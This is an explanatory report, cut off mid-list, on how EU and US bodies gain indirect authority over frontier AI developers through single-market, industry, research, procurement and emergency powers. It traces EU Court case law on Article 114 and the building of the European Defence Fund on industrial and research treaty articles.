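# How institutions acquire authority over frontier AI through indirect legal bases

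## Legal bases, indirect authority and accountability

On 29 April 2021 the European Union set up a fund to pay for research on new weapons and other military technology. The regulation's preamble, which EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/697* (2021) reproduces, cites four treaty articles as the legal basis, and all four concern industry or research, not defence.

An act's legal basis is the treaty article or statute that a public body cites as its authority for that act. The weapons fund has an indirect legal basis because the member states granted the powers behind it to support industry and research, and the EU used them for defence. Public bodies on both sides of the Atlantic have come to govern artificial intelligence similarly, using powers over trade, purchasing, research funding or emergencies that lawmakers mostly wrote before anyone had AI in mind.

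Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing documents, without separate training for each. Models leave the frontier category as more capable ones are released. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. They need huge amounts of computing hardware, electricity and capital, and large customers to pay for it all, and a government could withhold something they need in each of these areas.

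The choice of legal basis is unusually important in the EU because of a rule called conferral. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the Union may act only within the powers that its member states gave it in the treaties, and all other powers stay with them. The legal basis also determines the procedure, as Horn explains in *European Defence Under the Treaties*, so the choice of article determines who votes. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can annul an act that rests on the wrong article, and the risk is greatest where the right one prescribes a different procedure.

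Competence creep is the gradual growth of EU action into fields where the treaties give it little or no express power. People mostly use the phrase as an accusation, but every step may be lawful. A weapons fund adopted under industrial policy powers, for example, may really help industry. Any problem lies in the accumulation of such steps, because nobody ever votes on whether the EU should govern the field as such. The Court of Justice occasionally enforces the limits, usually lightly. Denmark asked it to annul the EU's entire minimum wage directive, and in November 2025 it annulled two provisions and upheld a large part of the rest (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-19/23*, 2025).

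### What the treaty articles allow

Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU, 2020), the single-market power, is the broadest of the relevant powers. It covers the "approximation" of national laws, which means bringing them into line, when the aim is to establish the internal market and make it function. If 27 countries each write their own safety rules for a product, a manufacturer selling in all of them has to satisfy 27 sets of rules. A single EU set can replace them. The article excludes tax, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees.

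It also requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to start from a high level of protection when it proposes market rules that concern health, safety, the environment or consumers. A market law can therefore lawfully contain many safety rules. A member state that wants to keep its own rule after such a law is adopted must notify the Commission and give its grounds. The Commission then normally has six months to approve or reject the national rule, which stands if the Commission does not decide in that time.

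Article 173 of the same treaty, on industry, is much weaker. It permits specific measures to support what member states are already doing for industrial competitiveness, but rules out harmonising their laws. *Legal Foundations for a New EU Industrial Policy* (2024), a working paper from Luiss university in Rome, calls this a "weak competence". Article 173 mainly lets the EU coordinate and spend.

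The research powers in Articles 179 to 188 also work through funding. The EU adopts a framework programme that fixes the priorities and the maximum budget for several years, then adopts specific programmes within it. It can also set up joint undertakings, which are separate bodies that carry out research programmes. Under Article 183, the EU sets the rules under which companies, research centres and universities take part. These rules are funding conditions, which recipients must meet to get public money, and they can work as rules of conduct.

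Article 122 is the emergency power. Its first paragraph lets the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decide on measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular if there are severe shortages of certain products. The second paragraph allows financial assistance to a member state in difficulties because of natural disasters or exceptional events beyond its control.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU can use Article 122 TFEU only in an emergency. *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the dispute. The Council's legal service holds that the whole article implicitly requires an emergency and that the measures must be temporary. The legal scholar Merijn Chamon points out in a 2023 study that the first paragraph does not mention a crisis, and that the Council has used it for two permanent frameworks, one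 for emergency support and one for medical supplies. Both stay in force indefinitely but operate only when a crisis triggers them, so the two positions are closer than they seem. It is harder to dismiss Chamon's broader conclusion that the EU, with its recent emergency measures, "is indirectly pursuing an economic policy", although the treaties leave general economic policy to the member states.

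The voting rules differ considerably. A qualified majority in the Council requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU population.

| Legal basis | Who decides | Parliament's part | What the act can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 114 (single market) | Parliament and Council, the latter by qualified majority | Must agree | Replace national rules across the EU |
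| Article 173 (industry) | The same | Must agree | Support national action, without harmonising laws |
| Articles 182(1) and 183 (research framework, rules for taking part) | The same | Must agree | Set priorities, sums and conditions |
| Articles 182(4) and 187 (specific programmes, joint undertakings) | Council | Gives an opinion | Fill in the programmes, create bodies to run them |
| Article 122 (emergencies) | Council, by qualified majority | No vote | Take economic measures, grant financial assistance |
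| Common security and defence policy | Council or European Council, unanimously | Gives its views | Launch missions and adopt decisions, but no legislation |

A government that could veto a measure under the last row can be outvoted under the others.

### The fence around defence

The common security and defence policy is the part of EU foreign policy that covers defence. Article 42 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* describes it as an operational capacity, with civilian and military assets, for missions outside the Union. Two other articles separate it from the rest of the EU's activities.

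Article 40 TEU prohibits the EU's foreign and security policy and its other policies from affecting each other's procedures and powers. Under Article 41(2) TEU, the EU budget covers the operating costs of foreign policy, except for operations with military or defence implications. The member states pay for those operations in proportion to national income, unless they unanimously agree otherwise.

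The second limit, Article 41(2), applies to spending that arises from the foreign-policy chapter of the treaty. A grant under the industry power arguably does not arise from that chapter, even if the recipient spends it on a missile. On this reading, the article keeps the budget out of military operations but does not restrict military research. A critic can reply that this reading leaves the limit with rather little effect.

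Avoiding a veto is not the only reason governments use treaty articles outside foreign and security policy. The treaties exclude legislation from that field, so governments that want a binding EU regulation on ammunition production, for example, cannot adopt one there even if all 27 agree. Horn sees a legal dead end, because the defence articles cannot be used to pass the law, yet the law's real subject is arguably defence. Meershoek (2022), in *Legal Basis for Regulating Military Strategic Procurement*, similarly questioned why the legislature used market powers for an EU directive on military purchasing when the treaties contain a separate set of powers with a military logic.

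### How a court picks the right article

Under the Court of Justice's standard test, the choice of legal basis must rest on objective factors that a court can review, chiefly the act's aim and content. Where an act has several aims, the judges look for the main one, which lawyers call its centre of gravity, and disregard the incidental ones. CVCE's *The legality of acts*, from an archive on European integration, summarises a 1993 judgment that a measure that harmonises market conditions only incidentally cannot rest on the single-market article. CVCE also summarises a 2000 judgment, in which the Court held that the article does not confer a general power to regulate the market.

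Some acts do have two main aims. The institutions must then cite both articles unless the two procedures clash, according to the legal research site Lexploria's summary of a 1991 judgment. An article that requires unanimity cannot be combined in one act with an article that gives Parliament a vote and the Council a qualified majority. The EU therefore cannot simply add a defence article to an industry regulation.

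A more specific article takes precedence over a more general one. The wording of Article 114 makes this explicit, since the article applies "save where otherwise provided in the Treaties". On the reading Mańko reports, the same rule applies within Article 122, where the paragraph on financial assistance takes precedence over the general one.

The Court has ruled both for and against the Council under this test. Parliament challenged sanctions on people associated with Osama bin Laden and an agreement with Tanzania on the transfer of suspected pirates, arguing that both foreign-policy measures belonged at least partly under justice and policing. The Court found the foreign-policy basis correct both times. In 2018, however, the Commission won a case over a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan because the Council had wrongly added a foreign-policy basis.

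The test's weakness is that the institutions whose powers are in dispute also write the text from which judges infer a measure's aim. A drafter who knows the test will cite the market or the competitiveness of industry in the opening recitals. Judges must also examine the measure's content, which limits this tactic because the operative articles have to match the recitals. The tactic can still work, however, because a grant scheme for arms manufacturers has the content of industrial policy whatever the motive behind it.

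### The American version

An American federal agency has only the powers Congress delegates to it by statute. The president directs agencies by executive order, a written instruction that needs no vote in Congress and that the next president can revoke. An order can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones. The Supreme Court set that limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Since a 2024 ruling, federal judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading as they used to.

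The American dispute is mainly about how broadly a statute's text can be read, while a European court also considers the measure's main purpose. If the text clearly covers an agency's action, the agency does not usually have to prove that Congress foresaw the new use. This makes broadly worded statutes on exports or national security attractive as indirect legal bases, especially because judges tend to defer to the executive on security.

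### Four routes to authority over a company

A legal basis entitles a public body to act, but to have authority over a company, the body must also be able to make demands that the company cannot refuse without consequences.

Regulating market access is the most familiar way for institutions to acquire indirect authority over frontier AI. The regulator can demand tests, documents, design changes or the withdrawal of a product, and a company that refuses loses the right to sell in that market and is often fined as well. The EU market has roughly 450 million people.

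As a customer, a government can also specify in its contracts where data must stay, what the supplier must disclose and which uses the supplier must permit. A company that refuses these terms loses the contract, which matters little if it has few public-sector customers. The loss is much greater if the government is the dominant buyer in a field, or if it expects its other suppliers to impose the same terms on their own suppliers.

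The EU can attach strict conditions to its funding, as it does with the European Defence Fund. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), published on EUR-Lex, recipients must be established in the EU or an associated country. Those under foreign control are ineligible unless the country where they are established approves guarantees. The Commission screens every proposal for ethical problems and must reject those it finds unacceptable. A company that refuses the terms loses only the funding. Article 173 would not allow the EU to impose such rules on a whole industry by harmonising national laws, but the EU can set them as grant conditions because this requires no harmonisation. *Consolidating Commission Executive Power Through the European Competitiveness Fund?*, an article in the journal European Papers, argues that spending now appears to be the EU's main means of pursuing political objectives.

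Emergency and security powers are the hardest for companies to refuse. Depending on the statute, a government can demand information, require companies to fill its orders first or require a licence for exports. A company that refuses can face fines, prosecution or the loss of foreign customers. Most such powers in Europe are national, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's emergency provision, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, more often affects companies through funding for governments, although in 2022 the Council also used it to impose a levy on the surplus profits of oil and gas companies.

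Developers are formally free to refuse the terms attached to public contracts and funding, which makes those terms easier to defend in court than a ban. But consent is a weak defence when a developer's rivals have already accepted the terms and the public body controls computing capacity that the developer cannot easily find elsewhere.

### Who can demand an explanation

Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. The power to impose consequences tends to be missing.

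Parliament's attempt to scrutinise the use of Article 122 is a good example. Since July 2024, under its Rule 138, Parliament's president invites the Commission president to explain why a proposal uses that article, preferably before the Commission formally adopts it. Parliament's legal affairs committee then checks the choice, and Parliament can ask the Court to annul the Council's act, but annulment requires a legal flaw in the act. If the Commission ignores the invitation, Mańko notes, the breach of Parliament's rules is not in itself a ground for annulment. A 2020 joint declaration adds talks between Parliament and the Council, normally for up to two months, on emergency proposals with an appreciable effect on the budget, but it gives Parliament no veto.

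Spending programmes raise a different problem. The European Papers article on a proposed European Competitiveness Fund objects that the Commission would have broad discretion within its own treaty role, and that others would have few means to hold it to account for its choices. The article finds little sign that the Commission would usurp another institution's role. A legal-basis challenge would not solve this problem, because the fund could rest on the right treaty article and still leave the Commission free to decide which recipients to favour.

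Courts can act only when someone sues, and that person needs standing, the right to bring a particular challenge. The European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the member states can challenge EU acts without showing a personal stake. A company usually has to show that the act concerns it directly, and often individually as well. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of its own. A developer that accepts a legally doubtful condition to keep a contract has little reason to challenge it, and the people it affects may lack standing.

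## 2000 to 2026: how the EU Court judged the stretching of single-market powers

In 1998 the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaties did not let it harmonise national laws in order to protect health, so the legislators cited the single-market power, the predecessor of Article 114. Germany, which the other governments had outvoted, asked the Court of Justice to annul the law and won in October 2000 (Case C-376/98, *Tobacco Advertising*).

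The market argument for the ban was that national rules differed, so a magazine carrying cigarette advertisements might be legal in one country and illegal in another. The Court accepted this for newspapers and magazines. But the ban also covered posters, cinema advertisements, and café parasols and ashtrays, and the judges could not see how prohibiting those would help cross-border trade. The law was also a directive, which member states carry out through their own legislation, and it let them adopt stricter rules, so a magazine that complied with it could still face a national ban.

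The judges refused to read the article as a general power to regulate the market, since that would contradict the principle of conferral, under which the EU has only the powers its treaties give it. Neither differences between national laws nor an abstract risk to trade or competition was enough to justify using the article. If they were enough, the Court reasoned, judges would have nothing left to review.

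Two other passages in the judgment were more useful to the losing side. The Court said that a ban on tobacco advertising in periodicals would in principle be lawful. It also said that once the conditions for using the article are met, legislators may treat public health as a decisive factor in their choices.

### The tobacco laws that survived

The EU's next tobacco directive, from 2001, capped the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette could yield, required larger health warnings and banned descriptions such as "light" and "mild". British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco challenged the directive before the High Court in London, arguing that it was really a health law, and the High Court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

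The Court upheld the directive in December 2002, in Case C-491/01, because cigarettes cross borders, national rules on them were diverging, and this directive stopped member states from blocking packets that met its requirements. Its caps applied even to cigarettes made for export outside the EU, which seem to have little to do with the internal market. The Court accepted the export caps because exported cigarettes might be smuggled back and undermine the caps at home. The ruling let legislators use the single-market article to regulate production for foreign customers if they could point to a risk that the goods would re-enter the EU illegally.

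In 2003 the EU banned tobacco advertising again, following the Court's remarks closely. The new directive covered advertising in the press, on the internet and on radio, and sponsorship of radio programmes and cross-border events. It did not cover posters, cinemas or ashtrays, and it guaranteed free movement for products that complied. Germany sued again, arguing that many publications rarely leave their own region, and lost Case C-380/03 in December 2006. The Court held that a law based on the article does not need an actual link with cross-border trade in every situation it covers. A market law can therefore regulate purely local activity if it also addresses a real obstacle elsewhere.

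### An agency that only gave advice

Earlier in 2006 the Court had decided whether the EU could also use the single-market power to create new institutions. The EU had used it to set up ENISA, an agency that advised on the security of computer networks. The United Kingdom argued in Case C-217/04 that giving advice does not harmonise national laws. It wanted the EU to use a residual treaty article, now Article 352 TFEU, whose unanimity requirement would have given every government a veto. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court on the case, agreed with the United Kingdom.

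The Court upheld the use of the single-market power to create ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It held that legislators may choose the method of harmonisation, which in a technically complex field can include setting up a body to help apply the common rules, provided its tasks are closely linked to the laws being harmonised. ENISA met this condition because the EU already had a set of directives on electronic communications. It also helped that the agency could not bind anyone and had a mandate of only five years. In 2019 the EU made the mandate permanent, again under Article 114.

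On the same day as the ENISA judgment, the Court ruled in Case C-436/03 on a new European form of cooperative company. The European Parliament had argued that the single-market article was the right basis for it. The Court disagreed, because the new form existed alongside the national ones and left national company law unchanged, so it did not approximate national laws. Under the two judgments, the article can support an agency that helps to apply common rules, but not the creation of a new legal form without harmonising national laws.

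### Security laws on a market basis

The Court has also ruled on laws whose obvious purpose was security. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States required airlines to hand over data on their passengers, and the EU approved an agreement on these transfers under the single-market article. Parliament challenged the approval, and in May 2006 the Court annulled it in Joined Cases C-317/04 and C-318/04, holding that the article was the wrong basis because the transfers served public security and law enforcement.

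That same year the EU adopted a directive that made telephone and internet companies store data about their customers' communications for six months to two years, so that the authorities could use it to investigate serious crime. Ireland argued in Case C-301/06 that the directive's main purpose was fighting crime, but lost in February 2009. The Court noted that the directive regulated what companies had to store but not how the police could obtain or use the data. Several countries had already imposed different storage duties, which were expensive for the companies.

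Both measures had much the same motive, but the storage directive survived the challenge to its legal basis because its drafters had left police access to national law. Legislators can apparently keep a security law within the single-market power, however strong the security motive, if they confine it to the duties of companies. The Court still struck down the directive in 2014 because it interfered too much with privacy.

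### Price caps before any national price caps

In 2007 the EU capped what mobile operators could charge customers for using their phones in another member state. Roaming calls had cost an average of €1.15 a minute. The regulation limited the price to €0.49 a minute for calls made and €0.24 for calls received, before tax, and also capped what operators charged each other. Vodafone and three other operators challenged it in the English courts, which referred the case, C-58/08, to the Court of Justice.

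There was little national law on roaming prices for the EU to harmonise, but the Court upheld the regulation in June 2010. Prices had stayed high for years and governments were under pressure to act, so the judges thought member states were likely to cap retail prices separately. National regulators could not control the wholesale charges of foreign networks, so an operator might then have to pay a foreign network more for a call than it could charge its own customer, and competition would suffer.

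*Vodafone* considerably extended what the EU could do under the single-market power. Legislators could set prices directly, with consumer protection as a main aim, and could do so to pre-empt national laws that did not yet exist. The Court considered evidence, including the Commission's impact assessment, but gave legislators wide latitude in predicting what governments would do.

### Short selling and the Meroni limit

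Short selling means selling a borrowed share in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. During the 2008 financial crisis, several governments restricted the practice in different ways. The EU replaced these measures with a regulation in 2012. Article 28 let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, ban short selling or attach conditions to it. These decisions bind investors without any action by a national authority.

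The United Kingdom challenged Article 28 in Case C-270/12, relying mainly on the 1958 judgment *Meroni*. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private bodies run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested the payments it had to make under the scheme and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion, because the outside body would then be making policy that the treaties entrust to the institution.

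The British government argued that ESMA would be making policy in just this sense. Deciding whether short selling threatens financial stability involves judgement, and experts often disagree about it. In January 2014 the Court rejected the challenge. It pointed out that ESMA, unlike the scrap-metal bodies, was a public body that the EU legislature had created. The judges then went through the limits on its power:

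- There must be a threat to the orderly functioning of financial markets or to the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders.
- National authorities must have failed to act, or have acted inadequately.
- ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.
- A measure lasts at most three months, unless ESMA renews it.

The Court found that these conditions defined the power precisely enough and allowed courts to review its use. Saying that they leave ESMA without wide discretion is generous, since its decision still depends mainly on how serious it judges a threat to be. After the ruling, *Meroni* still requires written conditions and judicial review, but it no longer prevents an agency from making difficult judgements within those conditions.

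The Court also had to decide whether a power to issue bans counts as harmonisation. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen argued that it did not, because Article 28 moved decisions from national authorities to an EU agency, and that the EU needed the unanimity article to do this. The Court disagreed, holding that legislators may delegate such powers to an EU body where applying common rules takes technical expertise and speed. ESMA used Article 28 in March 2020, when markets fell at the start of the pandemic, to lower the size at which investors had to report short positions.

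*Meroni* concerns delegation to outside bodies, so it does not restrict units within the Commission, such as the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### The test, step by step

The judgments add up to a test for laws based on Article 114:

1. National rules must differ, or be likely to differ, in a way that obstructs the free movement of goods, services, people or capital, or appreciably distorts competition.
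2. The EU measure must genuinely help to remove or prevent that problem.
3. If both conditions are met, legislators may pursue health, consumer protection or another public aim through the same measure, even as a decisive reason for its content.

The law must also respect fundamental rights, which the data storage directive failed to do. It must be proportionate and, under the principle of subsidiarity, pursue only aims that member states cannot achieve well enough by themselves. On complex economic questions, the Court usually asks only whether the legislature's choice was manifestly inappropriate. The single-market test does not apply to Parliament's case over the EU's defence loans, C-560/25, which concerns the emergency power.

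The first step became easier to satisfy in 2015, when the Court decided a case brought by Inuit organisations and others against the EU's ban on seal products. Marusvić explains in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation that led to it, without saying which member states, or how many, had the troublesome rules. Proposals in a few member states may then be enough to show that their laws are likely to diverge, and a government that wants EU legislation can help by announcing its own bill.

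There is some disagreement over how the third step fits with the other two. Marusvić reads *Tobacco Advertising* as ruling out use of the article when a law's real purpose lies elsewhere and harmonisation is only incidental. But the Court in that case explicitly allowed health to be decisive. The two statements are compatible only if "incidental" describes the law's effect on the market and not the legislators' motives. A law that legislators would not have proposed without a health motive can be valid under the article if it also removes a real obstacle to trade.

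### A drafting guide for legislators?

Stephen Weatherill, an Oxford specialist in EU law, argued in the German Law Journal in 2011 that the case law had become a "drafting guide". On his account, *Tobacco Advertising* established that the single-market power has limits, but it also gave legislators the vocabulary for staying within them. They learned to cite diverging national laws, likely obstacles and distorted competition, and the Court came to accept this as sufficient.

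The record since 2000 largely supports this. The Court does not seem to have annulled another EU directive or regulation for failing to contribute to the single market, and the second advertising ban looks very much as though it was written to comply with the first judgment. The AI Act's preamble likewise states that diverging national rules may fragment the market.

Still, the guide changed what the second ban did. The new ban did not cover tobacco-branded ashtrays in cafés, and it gave publishers a guarantee of free movement that the earlier directive had lacked. Even if legislators can learn to pass the Court's test, it limits them, because it forced them to drop part of the law.

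The more fundamental reply to Weatherill is that Article 114 is supposed to cross policy fields. Marusvić calls it a "functional competence rule", meaning that it sets a goal for legislators without naming a subject. Countries have different rules for toys or medicines mainly because they want to protect people, so anyone harmonising those rules has to decide how much protection to require. If the EU could not consider safety, it could only remove national protections without replacing them. The article also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection, which is hard to explain if its drafters thought market laws should be about trade alone.

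This reply explains why market laws pursue other aims, but not where they should stop. Gareth Davies, another scholar of EU law, argued in the European Law Journal in 2015 that a power defined by its goal has no natural boundary, because almost any difference between national laws affects trade somehow. Davies also thought such a power weakened democracy. Legislators who want to argue about smoking or privacy have to present their case as one about the market, and people who would accept less trade in return for something else find that the treaty already rules this out.

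Sacha Garben argued in 2019 that EU influence also grows outside legislation, through court rulings on free movement, non-binding guidance and the supervision of national budgets. On this view, a law under Article 114 is one of the less troubling forms of competence creep, because ministers and an elected parliament must vote for it in public. That seems right, although they vote only on the particular law.

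### Where an express exclusion still matters

The minimum wage judgment of November 2025, in Case C-19/23, concerned a directive the EU had adopted under a different power, Article 153 TFEU. That article allows the EU to set minimum requirements for working conditions but excludes pay and the right of association. Denmark, supported by Sweden, argued that a directive on minimum wages was plainly about pay.

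Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou agreed and proposed annulling the whole directive, according to Hurst's *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp*. The Court was more lenient. According to *The EU Court of Justice partially annuls the EU Minimum Wage Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Schjødt, the Court held that measures fall outside the EU's powers if they directly intervene in pay, but not if they affect it only indirectly.

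The judges then applied this distinction to Article 5 of the directive, on minimum wages set by law. They annulled the list of criteria, including purchasing power and productivity, that governments had to consider when setting such a wage. They also annulled a rule that prevented automatic indexation from lowering it. The official notice, EUR-Lex's *Case C-19/23* (2025), shows that they removed one whole paragraph and parts of two others.

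Denmark's victory was odd because the provisions it defeated did not apply to it, as it has no statutory minimum wage and relies on collective bargaining. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Denmark had also challenged, as a fallback, the provisions on promoting collective bargaining, which do affect it, but these were upheld.

An express exclusion can give judges a firmer limit to enforce than the general limits of Article 114. They can compare a provision with a word such as "pay" without predicting what 27 governments will do. But the exclusion removed only the most direct rules, and the EU kept a law on pay. Legislators had avoided the exclusion for health in a similar way, by regulating tobacco products through single-market rules.

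### Hungary's challenge to the media law

The European Media Freedom Act, adopted in April 2024, may be the hardest recent test of Article 114. It protects journalists' sources, sets rules for public broadcasters and state advertising, and creates a European Board for Media Services. Hungary challenged it in Case C-486/24 in July 2024, asking the Court to annul the whole regulation or, failing that, a long list of its provisions.

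The notice of Hungary's action, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-486/24* (2024), lists ten grounds. On legal basis, Hungary argues that the regulation's true aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law, and that it does not govern the economic side of the media at all. Hungary adds that the text does not make clear which obstacles to trade the regulation would remove. It also argues that some provisions intrude on criminal law and on the member states' responsibility for national security.

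*Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026), by Liberties, a Berlin-based network of civil liberties groups, argues the opposite. Liberties says that state interference has driven foreign companies out of some national media markets, and that outlets with state support compete unfairly with those without it. On this view, the regulation repairs the market and protects media freedom as a by-product. The Court's rules do not let such groups intervene in the case, so Liberties published its arguments, hoping the judges would take notice.

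Hungary's complaint about unidentified obstacles looks weak after the seal products judgment, which requires only a general description of them. The rules on state advertising also fit the single-market power fairly well, because a government that pays friendly newspapers clearly distorts competition. Hungary has a stronger case on the protection of journalists' sources, because the main objection to spying on reporters is not that it obstructs trade, even if it may well harm a newspaper's business.

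The Court may never have to decide, because Hungary might withdraw its challenge. Liberties described the case as pending in January 2026, and *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026) listed it in May without a judgment. Hungary got a new government later that month. Péter Magyar's party had won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament in April (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*), and Magyar promised to restore the rule of law. In June the new parliament amended the country's media legislation, partly to implement the regulation that Hungary was challenging. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a judgment or a withdrawal. If Hungary withdraws, the question will stay open until a national court refers it in another case.

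Hungary has already dropped two other actions, over EU-funded military aid to Ukraine. The EU courts removed them from the register in November 2026, according to *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. In September the judges had refused to hear an earlier case about the same aid, in which Hungary complained that a committee had excluded it from the vote. They held that they had no jurisdiction because the decision involved political or strategic choices in foreign policy. That restriction does not apply to laws based on the single-market, industry or research powers. A government that objects to an EU military programme may therefore get a fuller hearing in court if the EU has based the programme on industrial policy than if it has openly used its foreign-policy powers.

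## 2016 to 2021: how the European Defence Fund was built on industry and research powers

In 2016 the European Commission offered to help pay for the development of new weapons, although the treaties gave it no power over defence that covered this. It did have powers over industry, research and the single market, and had already used its market powers on arms purchases.

*The European Defence Fund* (Haroche, 2018), a study for the French defence ministry's research institute, describes how the Commission extended market rules to defence purchasing. The treaties let a government exempt arms production and trade from those rules to protect its essential security interests. The Commission argued that governments claimed this exemption far too freely, and it won some key cases at the Court of Justice. The threat of more cases helped persuade governments to accept a directive on defence purchasing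 in 2009. The European Defence Agency, an intergovernmental body that coordinates military research and equipment projects, had been trying to open up the same market with a voluntary code of conduct.

### From €90 million to €8 billion

Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission president in 2014, wanted the EU to do more on defence, and the conflict in Ukraine had made the idea easier to win support for. The UK's vote in June 2016 to leave the EU may also have helped. A Commission official told Haroche that the UK had not wanted defence cooperation at European level and that the work advanced after the referendum, though this "might be a coincidence".

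That same month, the office of Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner for industry, suggested a defence fund. Juncker took up the idea on the advice of Michel Barnier, who expected France to back it, and announced it in September. The announcement surprised even the Commission's own defence task force, which had to add the fund at the last minute to the European Defence Action Plan. The Commission published the plan on 30 November 2016, proposing EU money for joint research and the joint development of equipment.

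The first money went to a research pilot, formally a "preparatory action". The EU's financial rules let the Commission use such actions to test a possible future programme for up to three years without a separate regulation. The pilot received €25 million in 2017, €40 million in 2018 and €25 million in 2019. These sums were small for defence but large for the EU. According to *Financing European Defence*, an article in European Papers, the European Defence Agency ran three projects mainly with EU money, on subjects such as indoor navigation and swarms of unmanned sensors, with a total budget of only €1.4 million.

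The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092* (2018) then established the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, with €500 million for 2019 and 2020. The programme paid for the stages after research, such as design, prototypes and testing. Its only legal basis was Article 173 TFEU, the industry power.

In June 2018, before the industrial programme had started, the Commission proposed a full European Defence Fund with €13 billion for 2021 to 2027. The final 2021 regulation, available on EUR-Lex, provided almost 40% less.

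| Step | Years | EU budget | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research pilot | 2017–2019 | €90 million | Financial rules on preparatory actions |
| Industrial development programme | 2019–2020 | €500 million | Article 173 TFEU |
| Defence Fund, as proposed in 2018 | 2021–2027 | €13 billion (€4.1 billion for research, €8.9 billion for development) | Articles 173, 182, 183 and 188 TFEU |
| Defence Fund, as adopted in 2021 | 2021–2027 | €7.953 billion (€2.651 billion for research, €5.302 billion for development) | The same |

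Annual spending rose from an average of €30 million under the pilot to €250 million under the industrial programme, and then to just over €1.1 billion under the Fund. In 2024 the legislators added another €1.5 billion for technologies that the EU considers strategic, according to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex.

### Why the Commission chose industry and research

The main legal obstacle was Article 41(2) TEU, which bars the EU budget from paying for "operations having military or defence implications". Haroche reports that the Commission was divided over it. The Legal Service thought the treaty's drafters had chosen the broadest possible wording, so the Commission had to interpret the prohibition strictly. The industry department wanted to go ahead, and its side won on the research pilot by using economic arguments. One official said that "defence industry is like any other industry and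 produces jobs".

Article 173 was the legal basis for the industrial side of the Fund, and Articles 182, 183 and 188 were the basis for the research side. Parliament normally gives only an opinion under Article 182(4), but the legislators used the ordinary legislative procedure for the whole regulation, so Parliament had a full vote.

The preamble gives reasonable economic grounds for the fund. New equipment is becoming more expensive, and countries duplicate each other's work. Governments are almost the only customers and also control exports, so a company cannot develop a new system at its own expense and then look for buyers. An EU fund is a plausible remedy. But the preamble also says the projects should be "market-oriented, demand-driven and commercially viable", which fits poorly with products that hardly anyone except a government may buy.

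The Commission also had political reasons to use the industry power, which let it make the formal proposal and prevented any single government from vetoing it. Haroche found that many national defence officials had never worked this way. In the first Council meetings on the industrial programme, some asked when the Commission's staff would leave the room.

### How the funding rates worked

The Fund can pay all the eligible costs of research, feasibility studies and design. It normally pays up to 80% for testing and certification, but only 20% for a prototype. According to the preamble, governments usually decide at the prototype stage whether to invest in a product, and the low rate makes their commitment credible.

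A prototype that costs €100 million would therefore get €20 million from the EU before any bonuses. The rate rises by 10 percentage points if the project belongs to PESCO, a framework for joint defence projects among member states. It can rise by another 10 points if medium-sized companies account for at least 15% of the costs. Small companies bring a further bonus, which is larger if they come from different countries than the project's main companies. The bonuses together cannot exceed 35 points, so the EU would pay at most €55 million.

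The companies must show who will cover the rest, possibly their own governments. They also need documents from national authorities showing that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way. In most cases the project must include at least three organisations from three countries. These conditions apply to the whole project, including the part national budgets pay for, so the EU can apply its rules to a €100 million project by contributing €20 million.

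The bonuses for small companies also helped win votes. The Commission expected that a programme benefiting only the big arms-producing countries (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden) would not get a qualified majority. It proposed reserving part of the industrial programme's budget for projects with small firms from several countries, but opposed making their participation a condition of eligibility. The Council and Parliament compromised on higher funding rates.

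Companies that had never worked in defence also had an incentive. The regulation reserves 4% to 8% of the budget for "disruptive" technologies, which could radically change how armed forces operate. A company can apply for this money without partners.

### The case that the Fund was unlawful

The most detailed legal criticism came before the regulation was adopted. *Legal Issues Relating to the Establishment of a European Defence Fund (EDF)* (Fischer-Lescano, 2018), a report for the left-wing GUE/NGL group in the European Parliament, argued that the Commission had no power to create the Fund. The report gives the industrial programme's budget as €50 million, a tenth of the figure in the regulation, but its argument does not depend on that figure.

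Andreas Fischer-Lescano, a law professor in Bremen, began by applying the Court of Justice's main-aim test. The proposal called the programme a defence fund and limited its research grants to work "with an exclusive focus on defence applications". Its explanatory memorandum said the EU needed strategic autonomy to protect its citizens, which required key technologies. On this reasoning, industry was only a means to that end. The Commission's financial statement also listed the policy area as "Security and Defence".

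That is strong evidence, but Fischer-Lescano did not rest the case on it. The report considers three possible answers to the question of the Fund's main aim, and reaches the same result each time:

- If the aim is defence, the Fund belongs under the EU's foreign and security policy. The articles there provide no basis for such a fund, because they give the task to the European Defence Agency.
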